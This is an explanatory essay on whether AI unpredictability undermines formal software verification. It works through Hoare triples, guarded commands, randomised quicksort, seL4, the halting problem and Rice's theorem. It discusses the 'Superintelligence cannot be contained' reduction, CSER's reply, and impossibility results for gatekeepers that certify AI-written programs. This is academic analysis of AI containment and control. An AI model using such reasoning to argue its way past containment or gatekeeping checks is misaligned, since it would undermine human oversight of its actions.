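# Does the unpredictability of AI undermine software verification?

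## The claim and the terms it uses

Software verification is the part of computer science that tries to show, by proof or exhaustive analysis, that a program does what its designers require. A well-known example is the verification of seL4, a microkernel (the small innermost part of an operating system) with about 10,000 lines of code. A team under Gerwin Klein completed a machine-checked proof of its correctness in 2009, according to Klein's interview with Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Such proofs work from the text of the program, before anyone runs it. Artificial intelligence (AI) seems to pose a problem for them, because even the people who build an AI system often cannot predict what it will do next.

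Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks the unpredictability of AI is a permanent problem. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he calls it "a challenge for software verification" and for AI safety in general. By unpredictability he means that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" an intelligent system will take, even when they know its goals. He concludes that AI will never be 100% safe, but that people can still work towards safer AI because they can make some predictions about the systems they design. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), however, he says that anything short of complete safety is insufficient where the survival of humanity is at stake.

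The same paper quotes Klein himself, who has no professional interest in belittling verification. If someone builds a system with truly unexpected behaviour, Klein told Muehlhauser, then "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe", because nobody knows what it will do. That sentence packs most of the reasoning into one line. Spelled out, it comes to this:

1. Verification rests on the assumption that one can determine a program's behaviour in advance from its text.
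2. For some AI systems, it is provable that nobody can determine their behaviour in advance.
3. So the assumption is false of those systems.
4. A method that rests on a false assumption gives no assurance.
5. So verification gives no assurance about those systems.

In 1969 Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, stated an assumption very similar to the one in step 1. For step 2, Yampolskiy offers a short proof about systems smarter than any person, and he also cites Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns what no algorithm can decide about programs in general. Step 4 is close to what supporters of verification already accept. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as giving a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", so the guarantee is lost if an assumption is removed. According to the same document, present methods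 cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. Further work might change that, whereas Yampolskiy claims to have a proof of step 2.

Step 5 is a stronger claim than Yampolskiy usually makes. His earlier *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) allows that more computing effort can raise the probability that a proof or program is free of error, and denies only that the probability can reach 100%. The difference matters to an engineer deciding whether to verify software, because an argument can rule out complete assurance without ruling out all assurance.

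### Specifications, tests and proofs

A program is a set of written instructions that a computer carries out. Its specification states precisely what it must do or must never do. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, the specification might be that the output contains exactly the numbers in the input, in ascending order. A property is a condition on behaviour that many different behaviours can satisfy, such as "the output is sorted". Dozens of sorting methods satisfy that property, though they rearrange the numbers in different ways. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies it, which is why the specification also requires the output to include every number from the input.

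A specification can be wrong as well as incomplete. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes between the specification, the implementation (the code that does the work) and the state of the world that people care about. The code may not meet the specification, and the specification may not capture what people care about. A proof that the sorting program meets a specification for ascending order doesn't help a user who needed the list in descending order.

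Testing means running a program on some inputs and checking the results, such as giving a sorting program a thousand lists and checking that each comes out sorted. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he knew of an exception for programs with finitely many possible inputs, since one can try them all. For example, an engineer can check all 256 settings of a controller with eight on-off switches. This counts as verification, which means showing, by proof or exhaustive analysis, that a program or a model of it meets its specification. The sorting program has infinitely many possible inputs, so verifying it requires a proof. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), such a proof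 is attractive because it covers the full specification, which tests do not, although verification remains rare in the software that companies run.

Some writers use "verification" more loosely. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) uses it for any method that gives high confidence that a system will satisfy a set of formal constraints, so a good statistical bound might qualify. The five-step argument threatens verification in the stricter sense.

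Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, gives a small example in which one process, the producer, puts messages into a buffer (a temporary store) with room for *b* of them, and another, the consumer, takes them out. The computer may run a step of either process at any moment, so there are far too many possible orders of events to test them all. Lamport wants to show that the number of messages in the buffer, *n*, always satisfies 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *b*, which means that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one.

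He attaches a condition to each point in the two processes. He then checks that the conditions hold at the start, when the buffer is empty, and that if they hold before a step by either process, they also hold after it. The conditions therefore hold for as long as the program runs, and they imply the bound on *n*. This is induction on the number of steps the program has taken. The hard part is finding conditions strong enough that every step preserves them. "The buffer is not overfull" would not be enough by itself, because the proof also has to track where each process is in its code.

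### What a property is, exactly

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give the definition of "property" that makes such proofs precise. An execution is the infinite sequence of states that a program passes through, and a program that stops simply repeats its last state for ever. A property *P* is a set of executions. The program too determines a set of executions, namely all those it could produce, and the property holds for the program when every one of them belongs to *P*:

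executions(program) ⊆ *P*

Two kinds of property need different kinds of proof. A safety property holds when some stated bad event never happens. "The program never stops with an unsorted list" and the bound on Lamport's buffer are both examples. In Alpern and Schneider's formal definition, *P* is a safety property if every execution that violates *P* begins with a finite stretch that cannot be extended to an execution satisfying *P*. Any violation therefore occurs at a finite point that an observer could identify.

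A liveness property requires that some stated good event eventually happens, for instance that the sorting program eventually stops. No finite part of a run can violate a liveness property, because the good event could still happen later. Someone who has only watched the sorting program run for a week cannot conclude that it will never finish. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the sorting program is fully correct if it never stops with a wrong answer, which is a safety property, and it eventually stops, which is a liveness property.

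"Safety" in this technical sense covers much less than "safe AI" does in Yampolskiy's conclusion. A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the programming newsletter Computer Things observes, but it would be useless. Safety properties also don't have to concern harm, and "the output never contains the letter q" is an example of one that doesn't.

People can verify software by hand, but they increasingly use a verifier, a program that examines other programs and approves or rejects them. A verifier is sound if it never approves a program that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every program that meets the specification. Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM, compares program analysis to a bank's fraud checks. An unsound verifier is like a bank that lets a thief use a stolen card, and an incomplete one is like a bank that blocks a traveller's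 own card at a hotel desk.

Either property is easy to achieve without the other, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Useful verifiers often give up some completeness. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) studies verifiers that may answer "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know" when asked whether a program always halts. Under its definition, a verifier is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, however often it answers "don't know". If "don't know" counts as a rejection, an accurate verifier can be sound without being complete.

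The last term, "deterministic", describes a program that behaves the same way every time it runs with the same input and starting state, as a pocket calculator always gives 56 for 7 × 8. A program can meet this definition whether or not anyone could have predicted its output. Writing on AI often uses the word to imply predictability as well. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), for example, contrasts the unpredictability of modern machine-learning models with "deterministic software", as though a system had to be one or the other.

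### Systems whose behaviour comes from training

The argument is about systems that, unlike a sorting program, get much of their behaviour from training. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by repeatedly multiplying, adding and comparing large arrays of numbers. Programmers write the code for this arithmetic, but most of the numbers come from training, an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts them until the network's outputs on many examples score well on some measure. A language model is a neural network trained in this way to predict the next fragment of a text, and it writes by adding one fragment after another. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that acts on its surroundings to complete a task. Software around the model runs the commands it writes, such as opening a file or sending a message, and returns the results to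 it as text.

An AI model's program usually has no line that reads "if the customer is angry, apologise". If the model apologises, it does so because of the combined effect of its trained numbers. These numbers are part of the program's text, and one can print them out, but *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that even a very small model has a few billion of them, far more than present verification tools can usefully handle. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* adds that AI, unlike other software, can learn new behaviour and act semi-autonomously in novel situations. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* notes that engineers define the correctness of traditional software relative to a fixed and known model of the machine, whereas an AI system works in an environment its designer knows only in part.

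Yampolskiy's argument is about AI systems more capable than their makers, not all AI programs. He regards a tic-tac-toe program that never changes, for example, as fully controllable and safe, and people can verify it from its source code.

### Predicting actions and predicting properties

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. At each junction, the visitor cannot predict which way the car will go, but he is confident that it will reach the airport.

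Listing the turns beforehand would be action-level prediction, which means saying in advance exactly what a system will do at each step. The visitor can instead make a property-level prediction that whatever the system does will satisfy a given property. "The car eventually reaches the airport" has the form of a liveness property, and many routes satisfy it. His confidence falls well short of a proof because it depends on what he knows of his friend's intentions and competence, and the car might break down.

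For an AI agent, likewise, action-level prediction would mean listing in advance every command the agent will issue. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) instead proposes verifying, for example, that an agent can operate only within approved systems, a condition that many different sequences of commands would satisfy.

Yampolskiy's definition of unpredictability is about specific actions, and so are his examples. He writes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which move it would make on each turn and could predict only that it would try to win. Step 1 of the argument, however, refers to a program's "behaviour", and it is unclear whether a verifier has to foresee each action or only establish a property of them all. Klein's interview with Muehlhauser offers some support for each reading. Besides his remark about truly unexpected behaviour, Klein said that the designers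 of a self-driving car need not know whether an obstacle will be an animal, debris or a small child, so long as the car reacts properly to whatever is in its way.

Step 3 follows if "behaviour" means the same thing in steps 1 and 2. If its meaning changes, both premises could be true and the assumption behind verification could still hold.

A defender of the argument can also restate step 2 so that it concerns properties from the start. Rice's theorem is about properties, and so is some newer work. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed formal system can certify all valid behaviours once the shortest description of a behaviour exceeds a certain length, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for gatekeeping AI agents. Restating the step this way may remove the difficulty about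 the word "behaviour", but the argument then depends on whether a limit on certifying *every* program or behaviour prevents anyone from certifying the particular one they have built.

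## The assumption that behaviour can be deduced from the program text

Step 1 of the argument is that verification assumes one can determine a program's behaviour in advance from its text. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) opens with the classic statement of this assumption. Hoare writes that computer programming is "an exact science" because one can in principle find out all the properties of a program, and all the consequences of running it in a given environment, from its text by deduction alone.

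Hoare claims only that "all the consequences" can be deduced "in principle". Read literally, "all the consequences" includes every step the program will ever take, which would make this a claim about action-level prediction, but he isn't promising that anyone can do it in practice. Later in the paper he warns that proving programs will be difficult even for very able programmers and may work only for quite simple designs. Undecidability rules out a single method that would settle every question about every program, and he doesn't offer one.

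The words "given environment" matter too, because a program's behaviour also depends on the machine that runs it. Hoare's example is a tiny machine whose only whole numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. On one design of this machine, the sum 2 + 3 has no result and the program never completes the operation. On a second, the answer is 3, the largest number available. On a third, the count wraps round from 3 to 0, giving 1. Hoare lists nine axioms of arithmetic, such as *x* + *y* = *y* + *x*, that hold on all three designs. A proof that uses only those axioms is valid on all three, even if the person who wrote it does not know which one the program will run on.

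### From Turing's assertions to Hoare's rules

Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the method back to a talk Alan Turing gave in Cambridge in June 1949. Turing wanted to know how one person could check a long routine written by another, and he compared the task to checking the sum of five four-digit numbers. A checker who has only the final total must redo the whole addition at one sitting, because of the carries, but one who also has the total of each column can check the columns one at a time.

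Turing suggested that programmers can help in the same way by writing assertions, which state what is true of the stored numbers whenever the machine reaches a certain point. The checker then confirms separately that each assertion follows from the ones before it. Turing also asked the programmer to name a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops, which shows that the routine finishes. He had founded computability theory, the theory behind undecidability, in 1936, but he evidently did not think that its limits prevented people from checking a particular routine.

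Robert Floyd rediscovered the idea in 1967, and two years later Hoare turned it into a set of rules for program text. The rules are about statements now known as Hoare triples, which modern authors write like this:

{*P*} *S* {*Q*}

Here *S* is a program and *P* and *Q* are assertions. The triple means that if *P* is true before *S* starts, and *S* finishes, then *Q* is true afterwards. There is a rule for each kind of instruction. For example, the assignment *x* := *x* + 1 increases *x* by one, so for *x* ≤ 10 to be true afterwards, *x* + 1 ≤ 10 must be true beforehand. The rule for loops relies on an invariant, a condition that is true before the loop begins and that each pass preserves. The invariant is still true when the loop ends, by the same induction as in Lamport's buffer proof.

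Hoare's worked example divides *x* by *y* through repeated subtraction, where both are whole numbers and neither is negative:

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := q + 1
```

The specification is that when the program finishes, *x* = *r* + *y* × *q* and *r* < *y*. In other words, *q* is the quotient and *r* the remainder. The invariant is the equation *x* = *r* + *y* × *q*, and the proof goes as follows:

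1. Before the loop, *r* = *x* and *q* = 0, so *r* + *y* × *q* = *x* + *y* × 0 = *x*.
2. A pass through the loop replaces *r* with *r* − *y* and *q* with *q* + 1. Since (*r* − *y*) + *y* × (*q* + 1) = *r* + *y* × *q*, the total is still *x*.
3. The loop ends only when *y* ≤ *r* is false, which means that *r* < *y*.

If *x* is 17 and *y* is 5, the program makes three passes and ends with *q* = 3 and *r* = 2. The proof does not use the number of passes, and it covers pairs of numbers that nobody has tried.

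If *y* is 0, subtracting it never makes *r* any smaller, and the loop runs for ever. The triple is still true in that case, because it applies only to runs that finish, and Hoare acknowledges that his rules give no basis for proving that a program stops. Turing's decreasing quantity supplies the missing proof when *y* is greater than 0. The value of *r* falls on every pass and cannot go below zero, so the loop must end.

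In the argument's terms, Hoare's proofs provide property-level prediction. His assertions usually state "certain general properties of the values" of variables, rather than the particular value of each. He looked forward to a time when people had verified the program, the compiler (which translates it into machine instructions) and the hardware, and could therefore rely on the program's results and "predict their properties with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

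### Programs that leave choices open

The division program does the same thing every time for the same *x* and *y*. A sceptic could therefore say that the proof works only because the program is predictable. Edsger Dijkstra's guarded commands, which he introduced in 1975, show otherwise. A guarded command is an instruction with a condition attached, called its guard, and the machine may carry out the instruction only if the guard is true. Where several guards are true at once, the machine may choose any of those instructions, and nothing in the program settles which. Dijkstra's program for finding the larger of two numbers is:

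```
if x ≥ y → m := x
[] y ≥ x → m := y
fi
```

The specification is that *m* is at least as large as both *x* and *y*, and equal to one of them. If *x* and *y* are both 4, both guards are true and either line may run. If the first line runs, then *x* ≥ *y* and *m* = *x*, so *m* meets the specification. The same reasoning works for the second line with *x* and *y* swapped. At least one guard is true for any two numbers, so the program never gets stuck. This completes the proof, although nobody can tell from the text which line will run in a tie.

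In that program, both choices lead to the same value of *m* by nearly the same route. Randomised quicksort, a version of the sorting method Hoare invented, can take very different routes. It picks a random entry of the list, called the pivot, moves smaller entries in front of it and larger ones behind it, and then sorts the two parts in the same way.

The proof is by induction on the length of the list. A list with no entries or one entry is already sorted. For a longer list, suppose that the method correctly sorts every shorter list. Neither part contains the pivot, so both parts are shorter than the whole list and the method sorts them correctly. No entry in the first part is larger than the pivot, and no entry in the second part is smaller, so the whole list is in order. This reasoning holds for any choice of pivot, so the same proof covers all 1,000 possible first pivots in a list of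 1,000 different numbers, and every later choice too.

The random choices do affect how long the program takes. For 1,000 different numbers, quicksort makes about 11,000 comparisons on average but 499,500 with the unluckiest pivots. Nobody can prove that every run will need fewer than 20,000, because some possible runs need more. So unpredictable choices limit what people can prove about a program only when some of those choices could violate the specification.

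Meyer and Weber (2025), in *Meanings as programs*, build this idea into their definition of correctness. They treat a program as a relation between starting states and results, so one starting state may have several possible results. A specification is a relation of the same kind. The main condition for correctness is that for every starting state *s* that the specification accepts,

results the program can produce from *s* ⊆ results the specification allows from *s*

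The program must also accept *s* and have at least one possible result from it. Without this condition, a program that accepted every input and never produced a result would count as correct for any specification, since the empty set is a subset of every set.

Meyer and Weber also define a program called Havoc, which accepts any starting state and may end in any state. It meets only specifications that allow every result, so it cannot be verified in any useful sense. Nobody can foresee the steps of randomised quicksort either, but it can be usefully verified because people can work out limits on what it may do. Whoever writes the proof must show that every member of the set on the left of the formula is acceptable, whether there is one or billions, but need not know which one will occur.

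The definition covers programs that take an input and return a result. Meyer and Weber leave continuously running programs for later work, but Alpern and Schneider's definition of a property already covers them, since it compares sets of whole executions in the same way.

Set inclusion doesn't capture every requirement, however. Suppose a specification lets a program display any digit from 0 to 9, and the program displays the last digit of the user's PIN. Every run meets the specification, but the program leaks a secret. To rule this out, an engineer has to compare runs with different PINs and show that the displayed digit doesn't depend on the PIN. A digit chosen by rolling a fair ten-sided die would pass that check, so even verifying secrecy doesn't require predicting the digit.

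### Objections to proving programs correct

The best-known attack on verification is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979). They argued that proofs about programs would never make anyone more confident in the programs, but they did not deny that a program's behaviour follows from its text. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because many colleagues have read its proof, explained it to one another and used the result. Mistakes can survive even this scrutiny, and it took eleven years for anyone to find the flaw in one proof of the four-colour theorem. A program proof would be too long and dull to get such attention. They imagine a programmer with a 300-line program and a 20,000-line verification of it that nobody will ever read.

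They also thought that real specifications were too complicated. The payroll of the French national railway had more than 3,000 pay rates, for example, and the specification of an operating system could fill volumes and still be incomplete. Real specifications also changed daily or even hourly. And since every specification starts from somebody's informal idea of what they want, no formal proof can confirm that the specification captures that idea correctly.

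De Millo and colleagues come close to Yampolskiy's concern in one passage, where they write that changing a single line of a program can damage it in ways that programmers "cannot predict". But they are describing the effect of an edit, not the behaviour of a finished program. They conclude that a proof for one version of a program may be no help with the next, which would make verification laborious to maintain. That is a serious practical problem, but it is still possible to prove something about the current version.

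The objection that nobody will read the proofs is weaker now that computers check them and AI agents can write some of them. People have to trust a checking program instead of reading thousands of lines themselves. De Millo and colleagues considered fully automatic verifiers "out of the question". Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, crudely estimated a trillion-fold improvement over forty years by multiplying the large gains in computer speed by the gains in proof-finding algorithms, which had become at least a thousand times more efficient. The objection about specifications holds up better. Hoare accepts that verification cannot protect anyone against errors in the specification itself. But this difficulty applies to a payroll program as much as to an AI agent, so it has little to do with predictability.

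In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection. He argued that a running program is physical, so a theorem about its abstract text cannot guarantee what the machine will do. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson replies that physics is in the same position. Newton's laws are a simplified model of the world, yet they were accurate enough to land people on the Moon. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

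Fetzer seems right that a proof guarantees something about a physical machine only on certain assumptions. Hoare had already conceded this in 1969, when he wrote that confidence in a program's results is limited by the reliability of the electronics. But the gap between program text and machine also exists for a pocket calculator, so Fetzer's objection gives no special reason to doubt proofs about systems whose behaviour is hard to predict.

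Hoare's views changed more than his critics' did. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) tried to explain why software worked so well when programmers had proved so little of it correct. By crude estimates, professionally written programs reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines. Yet telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines. One analysis attributed several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but only about ten of them to software errors.

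Hoare gave the credit to strict management, testing, removing errors from products already in use, and over-engineering. As an example of over-engineering, he described extra programs that check a system's internal tables and reset any suspicious entry. Such checks had extended the average time between crashes from hours to months. This matters for step 1 because people had good reason to rely on a great deal of software whose behaviour nobody had deduced from its text. Without verification, they would still have had some assurance.

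By 2009 Hoare was describing his opposition of proof to testing as a "basic mistake", since engineers need both. But he also wrote that hackers exploit weaknesses that no reasonable testing strategy would remove, and that only automatic analysis of the program text can find them.

### A verified operating-system kernel

The seL4 microkernel is good evidence against De Millo and colleagues' belief that nobody could verify a system large and flexible enough to do a real-world task. Klein and his team reported in 2009 that it had about 8,700 lines of C code and about 200,000 lines of machine-checked proof. De Millo and colleagues were at least right that such proofs would be enormous, since this one was more than twenty times as long as the code.

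The team also assumed, without proof, that the compiler translated the C code correctly and that about 600 lines of hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware worked correctly. Klein told Paulson that the team still tests the kernel, including the code they assumed was correct and the configurations the proof doesn't cover. They also test how fast the kernel runs, how it works with other software, and whether its interface is what the designers intended. The interface test checks the specification itself, which the proof cannot do.

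Paulson says the evidence suggests that people do not find bugs in verified code. He mentions a study of C compilers in which researchers found bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, but in parts the proof didn't cover. This is encouraging, though the evidence comes from a small number of unusually careful projects.

An operating-system kernel is a useful test of step 1 because it has to serve application programs that its designers have never seen. Klein's team could not have listed the requests those applications would make, or in what order, but it proved that the kernel responds as specified to any request an application can make. The proof would still hold if one of those applications were an AI agent, though it would not establish whether the agent's requests were sensible.

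### Which assumption verification relies on

Taken literally, Hoare's opening sentence requires full predictability, but the rules that follow do not depend on it. His proofs assume only that, for a particular program and property, someone can find a proof that the program has the property, starting from the text and from stated assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. The proofs about guarded commands and quicksort need no more than this.

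The stronger demand does arise where a specification allows only one result. A payroll program has to print one correct amount for each employee, so proving that it meets its specification establishes exactly what it will print. Even then, nobody has to calculate the amounts before writing the proof.

Klein remarks that nobody can verify the safety of a system with truly unexpected behaviour. He is right if he means a system whose possible behaviour nobody can limit, because such a system is like Havoc. But if he also means systems that may take any of several acceptable actions, Dijkstra's program for the larger of two numbers is a counterexample.

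Yampolskiy's own example of the chess computer Deep Blue can be read in the same way. If a chess program always picks its move from a list, and someone has proved that the list contains only legal moves, then every move the program makes will be legal, however surprising. Proving that the program always wins would be far harder, because that depends on how good the moves are. So for the five-step argument to succeed, step 2 has to show that nobody can prove the properties that matter for safety, not just that nobody can foresee an AI system's actions.

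## What the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out

Among Yampolskiy's grounds for step 2, Rice's theorem comes closest to meeting that demand, because it is about the properties of programs and not their individual actions. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* lists it among the obstacles to checking proofs. *Unpredictability of AI* summarises it as showing that no effective method can decide whether a program will exhibit a particular non-trivial behaviour. The theorem is narrower than this summary, which taken literally would rule out Hoare's proof about the division program. The reason is easiest to see from an older result about whether programs stop.

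### The halting problem

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops when run on it. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every case. Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable for programs with no fixed limit on their time or memory.

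The proof is short. Suppose that a program called HALTS always gives the right answer. A programmer could then use it to write another program:

```
CONTRARY(p):
    if HALTS(p, p) = "yes" then loop for ever
    else stop
```

1. CONTRARY takes the text of a program *p* and uses HALTS to find out whether *p* halts when its input is its own text. If the answer is "yes", CONTRARY loops for ever, and if the answer is "no", it stops.
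2. CONTRARY has a text too, so someone can run CONTRARY on the text of CONTRARY.
3. If HALTS answers "yes" about this run, CONTRARY loops for ever, so "yes" was wrong.
4. If HALTS answers "no", CONTRARY stops, so "no" was wrong.

HALTS is therefore wrong about at least one program, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

Turing's proof produces a different troublesome program for each candidate version of HALTS, not a program whose halting nobody can settle. People may find the troublesome program easy to understand. For example, if HALTS answers "yes" to everything, then CONTRARY clearly loops for ever on every input.

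If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm that it does. No method can eventually confirm every case in which a program runs for ever. If such a method existed, one could use it while running the program, and one of the two would always give an answer, which would make the halting problem decidable.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from halting to almost every property of what programs compute. His theorem, as Fox (2024) states it in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, concerns properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. Such a property is trivial if every program has it or no program has it. Rice proved that these properties are decidable if and only if they are trivial.

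The proof reduces the halting problem to a question about the property. Take any non-trivial property, and suppose that a program which never halts on any input lacks it. (If such a program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Because the property is non-trivial, some program *A* has it. Now take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a program *B* that first runs *T* on *I*, discards the result, and then does whatever *A* does. If *T* halts on *I*, *B* gives the same outputs as *A* and so has the property. If *T* doesn't halt on *I*, *B* never gives an output and so lacks the property. An algorithm that decided the property for every program would therefore solve the halting problem.

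Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. Fox's example is the number of internal states of a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any algorithm. Some Turing machines have exactly ten states and others don't, but anyone can check by counting the states. But a question that refers to the text can still be undecidable. No algorithm can decide which programs have an even number of lines and also halt on every input. If one could, we could use it to decide whether any program halts on every input, after adding a blank line to programs with an odd number of lines.

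Fox also stresses that the theorem rules out only a single algorithm that can check every program for a property. It does not prevent anyone from establishing whether a particular program has that property. The phrase "a program" in Yampolskiy's summary could mean a particular program or every program.

### A program that does harm exactly when another program halts

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applied a reduction of this kind to AI safety. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system far more intelligent than the brightest people. The paper generously assumes that someone has already stated in a precise programming language what would keep people from harm. It then considers a procedure that takes any program and any input, possibly a description of the state of the whole world, and answers whether running the program on that input will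 harm humans.

To show that no such procedure exists, Alfonseca and colleagues describe this program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    run HarmHumans()
```

HaltHarm runs a program *T* on an input *I* and then runs HarmHumans, a piece of code that harms people and then finishes. *T* runs in isolation from the outside world, so it cannot harm anyone itself, and HaltHarm is harmful exactly when *T* halts on *I*. A procedure that could decide whether any given program is harmful would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as requiring a control procedure that blocks a program if it would do harm and allows it otherwise, so containment in their sense is also impossible.

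Fox disputes part of this. He thinks a contained machine must not leak secrets even while it is working, for instance by writing one on its tape and then erasing it. Containment would then depend on how a machine computes its outputs as well as what they are, so Rice's theorem would not apply. Fox concludes that we still don't know whether containment is decidable. He is right about Rice's theorem, but the main proof by Alfonseca and colleagues starts from the halting problem and can be adapted to his definition. A program could run *T* on *I* in a code that never spells out the secret and then write the secret on its tape, so it would leak exactly when *T* halts on *I*.

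The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge raised a more damaging objection after the paper appeared in a journal in 2021 and received wide press coverage. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers are interested in particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict.

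An example from the containment paper supports CSER. A busy beaver is the Turing machine with a given number of states that leaves the most marks on an initially blank tape before halting. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general. Alfonseca and colleagues reported in 2016 that the answer was known only for machines with fewer than five states, and that nobody had proved whether about 40 of the five-state machines ran for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a machine-checked proof, solving another instance of a problem that is undecidable in general.

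Alfonseca and colleagues foresaw the objection. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, so guaranteeing its safety would mean guaranteeing the safety of every program it might run. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. People could in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they carry out only the ones they have reason to.

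This reply is correct in principle, but it is less reassuring now that AI agents routinely write and run programs. A better reply is that a system can run arbitrary programs and still be verifiable. In HaltHarm, *T* can be any program, yet Alfonseca and colleagues know that it is harmless because it is isolated, and the danger comes from access to HarmHumans.

Suppose a system runs any program it receives and gives each one access to HarmHumans. No procedure can sort all the system's inputs in advance into harmful and harmless ones. But it is easy to show that the system violates the specification "never run HarmHumans", because someone could give it a program that consists of that one instruction. A verifier should reject the system, and its designers would have to put a barrier between the programs and HarmHumans.

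Alfonseca and colleagues would probably answer that a barrier strong enough to be safe would make a superintelligence useless. They write that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs powerful sensors and has the state of the world as its input. This worry is serious, since real harm does not come as a single labelled instruction that a designer can block. But it concerns how to write the specification and what people would have to give up for safety, and the halting problem settles neither. Rice's theorem also doesn't show that the safety properties of a particular AI system are unprovable, which step 2 requires.

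### What running a program can establish

In his conclusions, Yampolskiy quotes a passage from *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, a Nautilus article by Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who also worked on the containment paper. They write that Turing and Alonzo Church showed that it is impossible to ensure an algorithm has certain properties without running it. They say there are fundamental limits to verifying that "a particular piece of code" will always behave well, "unless we execute the code, and observe its behavior".

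Turing's and Church's theorems are about a general method for all programs. They do not rule out proving a particular program correct without running it, as Hoare did with a division program.

Running a program also cannot replace a proof. If running programs could always establish whether they will ever do something, it would be a general method of the kind that Turing proved impossible. For example, we can tell from the text of the division program that it loops forever when *y* is 0, but we could not learn this by watching it run. Reading a program can therefore establish claims containing "always" or "never" that running it cannot.

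### Which requirements evidence can confirm

Tomás Pérez-Acle works out how far this asymmetry extends in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. He imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that decides whether each may run. The gatekeeper can read the code and take as long as it likes, but it needs a certificate for every decision, meaning a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. He says that a set of programs is confirmable if some procedure eventually confirms every program in the set and never confirms one outside it. His results for three kinds of requirement are:

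| Requirement | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: the program never opens the safe | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: the published output is the same whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Response: the program eventually answers every request | No | No |

A certificate of violation for the prohibition is the number of steps after which the program opens the safe, since anyone can run the program for that long and check. Pérez-Acle shows that compliance is different by using HaltHarm with "open the safe" as the harmful act. HaltHarm complies exactly when *T* runs forever, so a procedure that confirmed every compliant program would also confirm every *T* that never halts, which no procedure can do.

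Leaks of confidential information can be hard to confirm. Suppose a program publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1, it first runs *T* on *I* and then publishes 0. If *T* halts, the published output is the same in both cases. If *T* never halts, the program publishes nothing when the secret is 1, which reveals the secret. But an observer cannot distinguish a program that will never publish anything from a slow one. Failure to respond is hard to confirm for the same reason, because a customer who has had no answer yet may still get one.

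Pérez-Acle proves that compliance with a requirement about visible behaviour can be confirmed only if a finite record of events can establish it permanently. He recommends writing requirements that can be confirmed this way where possible, for example that a program publishes a signed statement before it acts. However, many requirements that matter for safety are prohibitions, and it is hard to see how to rewrite them in this form.

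He also gives an example of a short, readable program that nobody can currently prove safe or unsafe. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but they have no proof. The program passed every test Pérez-Acle ran, up to a million steps. A similar program, based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

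A particular program whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture supports Yampolskiy's argument better than any theorem about programs in general. But the obstacle to verifying it is that nobody has proved the conjecture, and a proof would also show that the program is safe. An engineer who needs assurance can also avoid writing programs whose safety depends on unsolved problems.

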